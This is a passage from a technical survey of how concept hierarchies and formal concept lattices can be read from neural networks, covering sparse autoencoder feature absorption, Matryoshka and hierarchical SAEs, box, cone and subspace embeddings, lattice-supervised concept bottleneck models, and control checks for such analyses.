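The missing crosses may be recoverable because the reconstruction still contains the information. In the calculation above, √2 units of the combined feature contribute exactly one unit along p, as much as the general feature would have. In the real SAE, the "short" feature was only about a fifth as well aligned with the letter's direction as the main feature, but it fired about five times as strongly. One could therefore fill in the S column by projecting the reconstruction onto the letter's direction and applying a threshold. However, Chanin and colleagues obtained that direction from labelled tokens, so this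 method partly gives up the advantage of working without labels. They also suggest detecting hierarchies from the mismatch between when a feature fires and what it contributes, but leave this for future work.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in SAEs that had more features and in those that allowed fewer features to fire at once.

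### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training objective so that holes no longer lower the loss. A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries of features, each inside the next. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activation as well as they could on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions.

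Suppose the smallest dictionary contains "starts with S" but has no room for "short". The squared error on "short" is 1 if the general feature fires, because the reconstruction lacks only c, and 2 if it doesn't, because the reconstruction lacks p + c. The "short" feature in a larger dictionary can't reduce the smallest dictionary's error, because it isn't part of that dictionary's reconstruction.

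The results for Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active features per token, show a large improvement:

| | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The absorption rate is roughly the share of tokens whose first letter a linear classifier identifies correctly, but for which the letter's own features do not activate and another feature encodes the letter instead. Two points of explained variance seems a small loss for a table with far fewer missing entries. Training with five dictionaries also took about 50% longer.

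The nesting only encourages general features to come early and specific ones late. It doesn't specify which features belong under which, so the order between "starts with S" and "short" still has to come from the tokens on which they fire.

### Built-in hierarchies and recovered graphs

Muchane and colleagues built the links into the architecture itself. Their H-SAE has a top-level SAE and a small expert SAE under each of its features. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared it with five other designs on image data. For the others, they recovered a graph by linking a parent to a child when the parent usually fires on the inputs that activate the child. They used 500,000 images to build the graphs and another 500,000 to evaluate them. These are average results for four of the designs on CLIP, a network trained on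 images and captions:

| SAE | Features in the graph | Links | Features on the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |

A tree, or a collection of separate trees, always has fewer links than nodes. The first three graphs have more links than nodes, so some of their features must have more than one parent. H-SAE has 361 top-level features with 16 children each, so it is a collection of two-level trees.

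H-SAE had the most regular structure but the least meaningful one. Grandien and colleagues scored a feature as more specific when the images that activate it were more alike. H-SAE's children almost never scored as more specific than their parents. Some children may have been incoherent rather than general, since a feature that fires on unrelated images also gets a low score. The ordinary Top-K SAE did well on this test without any built-in hierarchy. Forcing a child to depend on a parent evidently doesn't ensure that the child is narrower than the parent.

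The version with nested sparsity, which has to reconstruct each input with a few active features and then with more, produced the only graph with many features below the second level. One branch runs from birds to chickens and then to roosters, hens and eggs. The link between chickens and eggs means only that pictures that activate "egg" usually activate "chicken" too. In another branch, swimming pools and billiards both fall under "pool", presumably because CLIP learned from captions. Such a lattice would order sets of pictures, so its links would need checking before anyone read them as "is a kind of".

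Grandien and colleagues also identified a softer form of absorption, in which parent and child both fire but a strong child tends to weaken the parent. Matryoshka training doesn't prevent this. The table is unaffected if every positive activation gets a cross, but a higher threshold can remove some of the parent's crosses. For example, if "bird" usually fires at 5 but only at 1 when "eagle" is strong, a threshold of 2 would leave those eagles without a cross for "bird".

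One of the SAE designs had no links at all on CLIP. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) proposed this design, which uses matching pursuit to choose features one at a time, fitting each to the part of the activation that earlier features left unexplained. Similar features then rarely fire together, so a test that looks for features firing together finds no links. The order in which features are chosen could still contain a hierarchy, but this test ignores that order.

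FCA can turn any of these graphs into a lattice. It uses the features as both the rows and columns of a table, with a cross wherever the row's feature is the column's feature or lies below it. The lattice preserves the graph's order and adds a node for each missing meet or join. These nodes follow from the graph alone, so they provide no further evidence about the network.

### No canonical set of features

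Even without absorption, the lattice would depend on the size of the SAE. Bussmann and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who found that when an SAE's dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest represent what the smaller SAE already captured, but more sparsely. Leask and colleagues concluded that SAEs have no canonical units of analysis. FCA therefore has no natural place to stop adding columns.

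Researchers can also split features into parts by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions that the first one learned. In an example that Chanin and colleagues cite, a feature for "Einstein" breaks down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The original features could then be the objects of another table, with the meta-SAE's features as attributes. "Einstein" would lie below both "German" and "physicist", even if the "German" feature never fires on the name. But the meta-SAE's features depend on its own size and sparsity penalty, so building the table would still require a choice of units.

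### Curves that become tiles

The number of features is particularly arbitrary when the underlying concept is a curve. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle. Two dimensions are enough to describe the circle, but the SAEs could slightly reduce their loss by "tiling" it with many features, each active on a small arc.

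A simplified calculation shows why the improvement is slight. Place n feature directions evenly around the circle, and rebuild each point exactly from the two nearest ones. With an angle of φ = 2π/n between neighbours, the average total activation is

2 tan(φ/2) / φ

which falls towards 1 as n grows. (A real ReLU encoder can't always produce the exact amounts, so this is an ideal case.) If the circle has many points and each activates its two nearest features, the table has n concepts for single features and n for pairs of neighbours, plus the top and bottom:

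| Features around the circle | Average total activation | Formal concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 10 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 18 |
| 16 | 1.01 | 34 |

Going from 8 features to 16 reduces the penalty by only 4% but nearly doubles the number of concepts. A researcher comparing the two lattices might think the second network had learned more about the circle, when only the SAE had changed.

The tiles preserve which parts of the circle are adjacent, but not the circle as a whole. No single feature fires all the way round, so in a table that also contains other inputs, the join of all the tiles is the top concept. For example, an SAE could have a feature for every weekday but none for "day of the week". Grouping related features first, as Engels and colleagues did when they looked for the weekday circle, could supply the missing column, but would require choosing a grouping method.

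### The lattice of a real SAE

Zhang and colleagues applied FCA to 36 SAEs of Gemma-2-2B, using 168,964 tokens made up of English letters as the objects. They compared the result with a hierarchy of prefixes, which can be determined without judgment because every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s".

Strict FCA failed because few features fire on every token that starts with a given letter, so the closure of almost every concept was the whole vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the rule to count one set as contained in another if at least 70% of its tokens are in the other set, and represented each concept by the smallest feature that covers 70% of it.

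This makes the data usable but no longer guarantees a lattice, because the relaxed relation isn't transitive. Suppose 7 of set A's 10 tokens are in B, and 70 of B's 100 tokens are in C. A then counts as inside B, and B as inside C, but all of A's tokens could be outside C, because 30 of B's tokens are. An order built this way therefore needs checking along whole chains, not just link by link.

Even with the relaxed rule, only 5% of the features chosen for letters matched their letter. The feature for "b", for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", where a "b" comes later in the token. Of 58,104 nested pairs of concepts, 0.8% had properly nested features. In 39%, parent and child had the same feature, and in 29% neither feature contained the other. In most of the rest, the parent had no usable feature.

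The figure of 0.8% understates how well the SAEs did, because over two thirds of the pairs involved three-letter prefixes, such as "str" under "st", and there is little reason for a network to have a separate feature for each of those. Pairs of meaningful word lists, such as weekdays under time, are more informative. Of these, 12% were nested and 60% were not, compared with 13% not nested when random subsets replaced the lists. The weekdays had their own feature, but it mostly lay outside the feature for time.

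Some concepts ended up under an unexpected parent. Because the letter features represent something like "this letter near the start", a token beginning with "tw" can activate both the "t" and "w" features. In one SAE the "w" feature was the smaller of the two, so "tw" went under "w". The spelling hierarchy is a tree, but the SAE's version allows two parents, which is a reason to use a lattice. In this case, though, the second parent comes from an imprecise feature.

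The study also gives evidence that the features that absorb a letter aren't children of the letter's main feature. About half of the tokens in the 7,067 absorbing features didn't start with the letter. In one SAE, the main "s" feature missed 682 tokens, and 306 of them went to a feature for "st" anywhere in a token, as in "estanding" and "RestController". These two concepts overlap, so the correct order would place neither above the other. None of the 7,067 features lay inside the letter's main feature, but that alone doesn't show that they aren't children, because an absorbed child such as "short" in the invented table also lies outside its parent.

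Allowing more features to fire reduces absorption but makes features less specific. In Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 features, when 40 features could fire per token, the parent fired in 41% of the cases where a child did. This rose to 91% at 160 features per token and 99% at 640. At 640, however, the main feature for a letter fired on at least half the tokens of nearly nine letters. For this task, 160 looks like a reasonable compromise, but there is no reason to expect the same number to suit weekdays or animals.

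In the sparsest Top-K SAEs, the parent had usually received a positive score but was discarded because other features scored higher. Putting a cross wherever the score is positive, before the SAE discards all but the top 20, would usually include the parent but would also add many other crosses. A typical feature had a positive score on 2 to 12% of these tokens, and even 2% of 65,000 features would mean 1,300 crosses per row.

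Starting from the SAE's own features gave better results than looking for a human hierarchy in them. For each feature, Zhang and colleagues found the smallest other feature that contained it, had a language model describe both, and tested the descriptions on new tokens. When the containing feature fired on fewer than 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs looked like a kind and its more general category, such as Reuters under news media, compared with only 3% when it fired on more than 10%. Of the contained features, 87% lay under one of these frequently firing features, so a usable hierarchy has to leave out the broadest features.

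Position in the latent space can also produce an order unrelated to meaning. In one experiment, clusters overlapped on a plane and none was a parent of another. The SAE's description of an inner cluster covered 92 to 95% of its outer neighbour, while the outer cluster's description covered only 70 to 73% of the inner one. The inner clusters therefore looked more general only because of their position.

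Meets were sometimes more informative than the features themselves. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of features that fired together unusually often, and a short description fitted the overlap well in 31% of cases. The overlap between a feature for ancient peoples and places and one for outdated things consisted of words about ancient times. The overlap between a feature for forms of "add" and one for verbs of sorting and arranging consisted of verbs for adding, inserting and deleting. Six of the overlaps had no describable pattern, and the features in some of those pairs fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

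## Training representations whose order is built in

Sparse autoencoders gave only a patchy order because their training did not require general concepts to contain specific ones. Another approach is to choose, before training, what kind of region represents a concept, and to treat one concept as falling under another when its region lies inside the other's. Training then positions the regions, which determines the order.

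### Intervals along learned dimensions

*Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (Clark, Lerchner and colleagues, 2021) defines such an order for the latent space of a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder trained to favour separate dimensions for separate kinds of change, such as colour and position. The report is purely theoretical.

They call the latent space the instance space. An instance is a point in it, with a value on every dimension. A concept restricts some dimensions and leaves the others open. The concept of a cannonball, for example, requires an object to be black, round and heavy but leaves its location open. Abstraction means dropping a dimension altogether.

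Two instances rarely have exactly the same value on any dimension, so Clark and colleagues let a concept specify intervals. The join of two instances takes the smallest interval that covers both values on each dimension, which is the operation that pattern structures use. The new part is a maximum length. If the interval for a dimension would be longer than that, the dimension is dropped. Here is an invented example with two pictures from a video game and a maximum length of 0.5:

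| | Colour | Shape | Size | Height on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ball | 0.10 | 1.30 | 2.00 | −1.5 |
| Second ball | 0.14 | 1.20 | 2.20 | 0.8 |
| Join | 0.10 to 0.14 | 1.20 to 1.30 | 2.00 to 2.20 | dropped |

The join describes black balls of about that size at any height. Without the limit, the concept would have kept a meaningless range of heights. Nobody had to label the pictures or list attributes.

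The meet keeps every restriction from both concepts and intersects the intervals where they restrict the same dimension. "Black circle" and "heavy circle" give "heavy black circle". If the intervals don't overlap, there is no meet, because Clark and colleagues chose to leave out an impossible concept with no instances. Adding one would turn the structure into a lattice. (They draw the order upside down, with instances at the top, so their "meet" is the join here.)

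Unlike in FCA, every combination of allowed intervals is a concept, even if no object fits it. "Pink elephant" is a concept in this space, while in a table of real animals it would be at the bottom of the lattice with every other empty combination. Because every combination is allowed, the order contains no rules linking one dimension to another. It therefore leaves out laws of the kind Lotze wanted, such as that feathered things lay eggs.

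Clark and colleagues propose finding concepts by taking joins of instances. For each picture, a β-VAE gives a bell curve of likely values on every dimension rather than an exact value. To join two pictures, the procedure therefore looks on each dimension for the shortest interval that contains both true values with a probability above some threshold. It drops the dimension if no interval within a maximum length qualifies.

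Suppose the threshold is 90% and the maximum length is 1. If the two curves have means of 0 and 0.4 and standard deviations of 0.1, the shortest interval that meets the threshold runs from about −0.16 to 0.56, so the method keeps the dimension. If one of the standard deviations were 1, an interval of length 1 would contain the value from that curve with a probability of at most 38%, and the method would drop the dimension. A blurred picture could therefore remove colour from the concept of a cannonball even though both balls were black. Extending the method to more than two pictures is left for future work.

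The method also depends on the β-VAE learning suitable dimensions. If two coordinates each recorded a mixture of colour and size, dropping one coordinate would lose some information about both properties. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that substantial experimentation is needed to determine whether such networks separate dimensions well enough.

### Cones, boxes and hyperbolic space

Regions can also be trained directly on examples of the order, such as "an eagle is a bird". *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (Vilnis, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes an early method of this kind called order embeddings. Order embeddings represent each concept as a point with no negative coordinates. One concept falls under another if each of its coordinates is at least as large as the other's. A concept's region contains every point whose coordinates are all at least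 as large as the concept's own, so any two regions overlap.

This is a problem when the size of a region represents a probability. In one version, a concept at (x₁, x₂) has probability e^(−x₁−x₂). If "dog" is at (2, 0) and "plant" is at (0, 2), each has probability 0.135 and their overlap has probability 0.018, the same as if they were independent. Moving the points can make the overlap more likely than independence implies, but never less. So learning that something is a plant can never make it less likely to be a dog.

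Vilnis and colleagues replaced these regions with boxes, which have a lower and an upper limit on every dimension. Two boxes can be completely separate. The meet of two boxes is their overlap, the join is the smallest box that contains both, and the volume of a box is its probability. The model doesn't have to learn transitivity, because a box inside a second box is also inside any third box that contains the second.

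Boxes are harder to train. If the boxes for "eagle" and "bird" start far apart, moving either slightly leaves their overlap at zero, so the overlap provides no gradient for training. Vilnis and colleagues avoid this by using P(a) + P(b) − P(a ∨ b), where a ∨ b is the smallest box containing both a and b. This quantity can never exceed the true overlap. Increasing it enlarges the two boxes and shrinks the one that contains them, until the two boxes touch.

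Other researchers instead used hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a tree grows with depth. *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2019) describes it as a continuous version of a tree. *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* (2018) gives each point a cone that contains the concepts below it. *Modeling Heterogeneous Hierarchies with Relation-specific Hyperbolic Cones* (2021) extends the idea to databases with several hierarchies at once, such as "is a" and "part of". Cones can be ordered by containment, but the overlap of two cones need not be a cone, so two concepts may have no meet.

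### The cost of a join

As in a concept lattice, the join of two intervals or boxes can contain things that belong to neither. Take three intervals on a line: A = [0, 1], B = [2, 3] and C = [4, 5]. The smallest interval containing A and C is [0, 5], so

A ∨ C = [0, 5]

which contains all of B, although B overlaps neither A nor C.

Suppose the line is the wavelength of light on a convenient scale, with A for blue, B for green and C for red. Chlorophyll absorbs blue and red light strongly and green light much less. "Light that chlorophyll absorbs strongly" is a natural concept, but no interval can represent it, because any interval that includes blue and red also includes green. Clark and colleagues' maximum length doesn't help, because with a limit of 3 the join drops wavelength and becomes "light of any colour".

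The example also breaks the distributive law of ordinary logic, which allows "X and (Y or Z)" to be rewritten as "(X and Y) or (X and Z)". With intervals, the two sides differ:

B ∧ (A ∨ C) = B ∧ [0, 5] = B

(B ∧ A) ∨ (B ∧ C) = ∅ ∨ ∅ = ∅

For the search "green, and either blue or red", the first calculation would return everything green and the second would return nothing. A join is the nearest available generalisation of two concepts, so reading it as "or" leads to mistakes.

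Concept lattices can break the distributive law too. In the four-animal table, the join of "flies" and "mammal" is the top concept, so its meet with "feathered" contains the eagle and the penguin. Taking the meet of "feathered" with each concept first, then joining the results, gives only the eagle. An extra column would restore the law there, and an extra dimension can do the same for boxes. If a second dimension records how strongly leaves absorb the light, with [2, 3] for blue and red and [0, 1] for green, the join of blue and red is [0, 5] × [2, 3], which no longer overlaps green.

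### Subspaces

In *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025), Moreira, Marinho and colleagues represent each concept as a subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin. They wanted to support negation, which boxes don't because the region outside a box is not a box. Broader concepts have subspaces with more dimensions. The meet of two concepts is the intersection of their subspaces, the join is the smallest subspace containing both, and the negation of a concept is everything perpendicular to its subspace.

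A subspace i has a projection matrix Pᵢ, which maps any point to the nearest point of the subspace. The trace of this matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) equals the number of dimensions. The degree to which i falls under j is

Inclusion(i ⊑ j) = Tr(PᵢPⱼ) / Tr(Pᵢ)

If "dog" is a line and "animal" is a plane containing it, dog falls under animal to degree 1 and animal falls under dog to degree 1/2.

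Training normally works by small adjustments, but the dimension of a subspace can only change by whole numbers. Moreira and colleagues therefore give every direction a weight of s²/(s² + λ), where s is its learned strength. With λ = 0.2, the value in their WordNet experiments, a strength of 1 gives a weight of 0.83 and a strength of 0.1 gives 0.05, so training can add or remove a direction gradually. This makes the order only approximate. A concept whose directions all have a weight of 0.83 falls under itself only to degree 0.83, and Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the logical operations are approximations too.

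Even exact subspaces don't obey the distributive law. In a plane, the lines through the origin at 0 and 90 degrees have the whole plane as their join. The plane contains the 45-degree line, but that line meets each of the other two only at the origin. It also lies neither inside the 0-degree line nor inside that line's negation, the 90-degree line. The law does hold if every concept uses axes from one shared perpendicular set, because a concept is then a list of axes, like a row of crosses in a cross-table. However, the training doesn't require concepts to share such a set.

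The first test was to store the hierarchy of 82,115 nouns in WordNet. Subspaces of a 128-dimensional space reached a mean average precision of 98.6%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary vectors of 128 numbers and 92.8% for the better of two hyperbolic methods with vectors of 10 numbers. Training and testing used the same relations, so the scores measure how well each method memorized them. The subspace method had far more capacity for this because it trained a 128 × 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers, for each noun.

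A second test held some relations back. Training always included the direct links, such as eagle to bird and bird to animal, plus a varying share of the relations that follow from them, such as eagle to animal. The test used other relations of this second kind, mixed with ten times as many false ones. These are the F1 scores, in per cent, including umbral half-spaces, the strongest of the rival methods:

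| Implied relations seen in training | Order embeddings | Hyperbolic cones | Umbral half-spaces | Subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.0 | 32.4 | 52.2 | 53.4 |
| 10% | 69.7 | 84.9 | 89.4 | 94.3 |
| 25% | 79.4 | 90.8 | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| 50% | 84.1 | 93.8 | 97.0 | 95.5 |

The score of 53.4 in the top row is the most revealing result. Every true relation in the test follows from the direct links by transitivity, so regions that satisfied all those links exactly would have got every true relation right. The score fell short because the links held only approximately, or because many false relations were also classified as true. Even though containment is transitive, the learned order can be poor if training only approximates containment.

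Encouragingly, the number of dimensions the model used for a noun had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the noun's level in WordNet, although nobody had specified that number.

Moreira and colleagues also trained sentence encoders on about 550,000 pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first implies the second. On ordinary pairs, subspaces were barely more accurate than vectors (91.9% against 91.7% with the larger encoder). Their advantage appeared on combinations that the training hadn't included. For example, given a sentence about two children eating sandwiches on a picnic blanket, the model had to reject "people are eating, and people are sitting directly on the grass".

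For combinations with "not", subspaces scored between 90 and 96 on a scale where 50 is chance, and vectors scored between 49 and 69. This comparison slightly favors subspaces, because the vector method represented "not" by subtraction and passed the result to a classifier that had never been trained on subtracted vectors. For combinations with only "and", which boxes could also handle, the gap was smaller. Subspaces scored 95 to 97 and boxes scored 90 to 92.

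The training also adjusted the sentence encoder, so the inclusions describe the retrained encoder and can't be attributed to the original one. Other researchers measured convex regions and attribute directions in networks that were already trained, so those results do describe the original networks.

### When containment is too easy

Containment is informative only if it could have failed. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) encountered this problem in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* when they compared SAEs with concept bottleneck models (CBMs). A CBM is a classifier that first predicts human-labelled attributes, such as "white body" and "orange legs", and then predicts the class from those attributes alone.

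Both methods learn a list of directions and combine them with coefficients that are never negative. All the points that such combinations can reach form a cone:

cone(D) = {α₁D₁ + … + αₙDₙ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0}

The whole list shares one cone, not one for each concept, so this doesn't order "eagle" under "bird". Rocchi and colleagues instead asked whether the SAE's cone contains the CBM's directions, which would suggest that the SAE had found the attributes people care about. They approximated each CBM direction with a combination of a few SAE features, and defined coverage as the share of the directions' total squared length that these combinations reproduced.

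Random, untrained SAEs scored higher than trained ones on all six combinations of network and dataset. For a vision transformer and photographs from ImageNet, coverage was 0.91 for the random SAE and 0.01 for the trained one. Geometry may explain the difference. Nonnegative combinations of two perpendicular directions reach only a quarter of the points in a plane, but those of three directions 120 degrees apart reach all of them. The SAEs had twice as many features as dimensions, and that many random directions have a 50% chance of reaching every point, whatever the number of dimensions.

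The trained SAEs did better on measures that used actual pictures. In the same example, a linear formula using the trained SAE's activations explained 76% of the variation in the CBM's attribute scores, compared with 20% for the random SAE. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that coverage should never be used alone. The same caution applies to boxes and subspaces, because a large enough one contains everything.

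### Supervising a network with a lattice

The methods above choose a geometry and learn where to place concepts within it. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* starts from a finished concept lattice and trains an image classifier to follow it. An ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts all its attributes at one layer near the end of the network, while the paper's FoCA CBM predicts general attributes in the middle and specific ones later.

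The lattice comes from a table with classes as objects. Each level of the lattice supplies two training targets:

- The attribute set of a level is every attribute that appears in the intent of some concept at that level.
- The class group of an image is every class that shares a concept with the correct class at that level.

Suppose one level contains the extents {dog, cat}, {cat, tiger} and {tiger, zebra}. The group for a picture of a cat is {dog, cat, tiger}. At lower levels of the lattice, this group shrinks until it contains only the cat.

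The researchers next decide which part of the network should learn each level of the lattice. The networks consist of a few blocks of layers, four in the ResNets used in the main experiments. For each block, the researchers sort the training images' activations into as many clusters as there are classes and count the different classes in each cluster. The average count is the block's class-cluster density. For each lattice level, they calculate the average number of classes in an extent. They assign the level to the earliest block whose density is no greater than that average.

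For example, if the four blocks had densities of 7, 5, 3 and 1.2, a level whose concepts contain 3.4 classes on average would go to the third block, because it is the first that separates the classes finely enough. The last block gets the most specific level.

Training jointly minimises errors in the attributes, the class groups and the final answer. The first two have small weights, typically 0.01. Each block's class scores are also multiplied by the previous block's confidence in each class, a number between 0 and 1, so that a class ruled out early should stay out. As printed, the formula does this only for positive scores. Multiplying a score of −5 by 0.01 gives −0.05, which raises the class's probability from 0.7% to 49%. Training can adapt to this because errors are measured after the multiplication, but the step doesn't eliminate classes the way its description suggests.

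The main experiments used AwA2, with its 85 attributes chosen by experts, and two sets of 100 classes, ImageNet100 and CIFAR100, each with 700 attributes written by GPT-3. They compared FoCA CBM with ten other concept-based models. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| | Standard CBM | Best of the ten baselines | FoCA CBM | FoCA CBM with a GPT-4 hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 91.9 | 91.5 |
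| AwA2 | 90.4 | 93.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR100 | 76.6 | 79.1 | 79.5 | 80.4 |

FoCA CBM beat the baselines clearly on ImageNet100 and narrowly on CIFAR100, but not on AwA2. For the model in the last column, GPT-4 sorted the attributes into a general set and a specific set and grouped the classes, without computing a lattice. This model did about as well as FoCA CBM, which isn't surprising, because FoCA CBM used only two levels of its lattice in these experiments. A simpler version that placed both attribute sets after the last block scored 82.4% on CIFAR100, higher than any model in the table.

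The stronger claim is about structure inside the network, where FoCA CBM's clusters mixed fewer classes than any baseline's. Their impurity, which is 0 when each cluster contains one class, averaged 0.573 across the blocks on ImageNet100, compared with 0.659 for the best baseline. But only FoCA CBM was trained to separate groups of classes in the middle of the network, so we would expect it to do better there. A fairer baseline would also be trained with class labels at the middle blocks, but without a lattice.

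Giving half the images wrong class groups reduced accuracy on ImageNet100 from 91.4% to 29.0%, which the paper presents as evidence that the order matters. However, removing the attribute and group errors from training altogether reduced it to 29.2%. A standard CBM gets 88.3% without a lattice, so both drops mostly indicate that this particular design needs useful targets at its middle blocks.

The other control switched off a random 1% of the attributes. Accuracy on ImageNet100 fell from 91.9% to 60.6% with the FCA lattice, but only from 91.5% to 89.2% with GPT-4's hierarchy. The paper interprets the small drop as concept leakage, a fault in which a network's attribute scores carry information unrelated to the attributes' names. But the large drop could also be due to fragility. An average class has 18 of the 700 attributes, so seven random deletions would miss all of them about 83% of the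 time. A network that relied on the attributes present should therefore have lost far fewer answers, unless the deletions happened to include an attribute as common as "an animal".

### An order that people supplied

FoCA CBM is easier to interpret than an ordinary classifier. If it mistakes a dog for an elephant, an assessor can look for the block where "dog" dropped out of the class group and correct the general attributes there. In tests on misclassified ImageNet100 images, corrections at that block fixed more mistakes than corrections at the last layer.

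The reliability of the reading depends on the attribute predictions. With the weighting that gave the best classification accuracy, attribute accuracy on ImageNet100 was 88.5%. If that is the share of all attributes predicted correctly, answering "absent" every time would score about 97%, because only 2.6% of the cells in the table have crosses. Giving the attributes a hundred times more weight raised their accuracy to 95.2% but lowered classification accuracy by three to four points.

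The class groups also keep less of the lattice than the name suggests. In the cat example, the dog and tiger end up in one group because each shares a concept with the cat, even if they share none with each other at that level. Large lattices make this worse. The third level from the bottom of AwA2's lattice has 3,038 concepts, each with at least three animals, so each animal belongs to at least 182 of them on average, and its group could easily include most of the 50 animals.

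Most importantly, the lattice exists before the network sees any pictures, so it doesn't depend on what the network learns. A successful network reproduces the lattice because training penalised departures from it. For example, one of the attribute lists from GPT-3 gives the electric ray, a fish, both "fish" and "mammal" as attributes. The lattice therefore places the ray under "mammal", and training rewards the network for doing the same. Finding electric rays among the mammals after training would reveal a mistake in the list, but not how a network trained without the lattice would classify them.

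## Testing whether the lattice belongs to the network

A lattice computed from a network's activations could come from the researcher's choice of attributes, the fitting method or chance, even when nobody trained the network to follow a lattice. Six checks help separate these from structure in the network itself. They are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so a lattice that fails an early check doesn't need a user study.

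| Check | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict the crosses for new objects and new attributes | The predictions hold for branches left out of the fitting | They hold only for close relatives of the fitted objects |
| 2. Run the same pipeline on random directions, shuffled labels and an untrained network | The real lattice scores clearly higher than each control | Some control scores about the same |
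| 3. Check that a graded order really is an order | No loops or broken chains | "Eagle" falls under "bird" and "bird" under "animal", but "eagle" doesn't fall under "animal" |
| 4. Repeat with other thresholds, layers, seeds and objects | Most inclusions return, far more than in shuffled tables | Small changes in the settings rearrange the order |
| 5. Change an attribute inside the network | The judgments that the lattice links to it change, and others stay the same | Nothing changes, or unrelated judgments change too |
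| 6. Ask people to predict the network's answers | They do better with the lattice than with a plain list of its attributes | They like the lattice but predict no better |

### New objects and new attributes

A direction fitted to poodles will usually work on spaniels, so the test objects should come from whole branches that the fitting never used. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* does this for child-parent pairs, such as Tokyo and Japan. For places, Sakata and colleagues fitted their maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. Across five domains, they recovered the right parent from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden vectors 75% of the time, compared with 40% for a method based on average vectors. The test may leak information, because the vector for "Japan" comes from prompts that also name places in Japan. A stricter test would leave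 out Tokyo's prompt when testing Tokyo.

Closure lets the lattice predict which objects the network will give a new attribute, one that was not used to build the lattice. Suppose the network's answers indicate that the robin and the owl have a syrinx, the vocal organ of birds. If the closure of {robin, owl} is the set of all birds, the lattice predicts that the network will also give the eagle a syrinx, but not the bat. The lattice adds something to the distances between objects only if these predictions are better than those of a simpler rule that extends the attribute to whatever lies nearest to the robin and the owl.

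Someone who controls the training can create the gaps on purpose. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this for a model that answers questions about pictures. One removes the question "Is this a bird?" for parrots but keeps it for crows, which leaves some cells of the table empty. The other removes "bird" as a correct label, which removes the whole column. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) uses invented words so that a model can't have learned the answers elsewhere. One entity gets a new property while its sibling doesn't, and six entities in other branches get control properties. A model that has learned the hierarchy should extend the new property to the sibling more readily than it extends the control properties.

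### Random directions, shuffled labels and untrained networks

The controls in the second check each remove something different:

- Random directions keep the network but discard the fitted attributes.
- Shuffled labels keep the network and the fitting method but break the link between objects and attributes.
- An untrained network keeps the architecture and the inputs but has learned nothing.

The parents have to be shuffled before the maps are fitted. Sakata and colleagues fitted their maps on correct labels and shuffled the parents only at test time, and accuracy fell from 0.74–0.84 to 0.007–0.018. This drop rules out the possibility that the method only tells broad concepts from narrow ones. But any classifier drops to chance when its answers are compared with shuffled ones, so the result doesn't show how well the method could fit meaningless labels.

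In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) predicted the attributes of 541 nouns from BERT's input embeddings and got an F1 score of 0.25. When they replaced each noun's categories with random ones before fitting, so that a raven could be a fruit and a building, the score fell only to 0.23. Categories are probably too small a part of the table to affect the total much, since an average noun has 13 attributes and the raven has only three categories. The category columns matter most for a lattice, so they need a separate score.

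The same study shows why scores should be compared with a ceiling as well as a baseline. When Herasimchyk and colleagues used the table to predict itself, the score was only 0.27, because two thirds of the attributes each belong to only one noun and the method can't learn them from other nouns. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the ceiling, as is the 0.23 obtained with nonsense categories.

Their strangest control used a dataset in which people had rated words on 62 dimensions, such as brightness. They replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the dimension. The correlation between predictions and targets was still above 0.7, compared with 0.74 for the real ratings. Long dimension names get large numbers for nearly every word, so a single ranking of the dimensions probably predicts the targets well whatever the word.

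SAEs have a similar problem, since a feature can have a clear label that describes only the text and nothing the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features got interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. This can happen because even a random network gives similar inputs similar activations.

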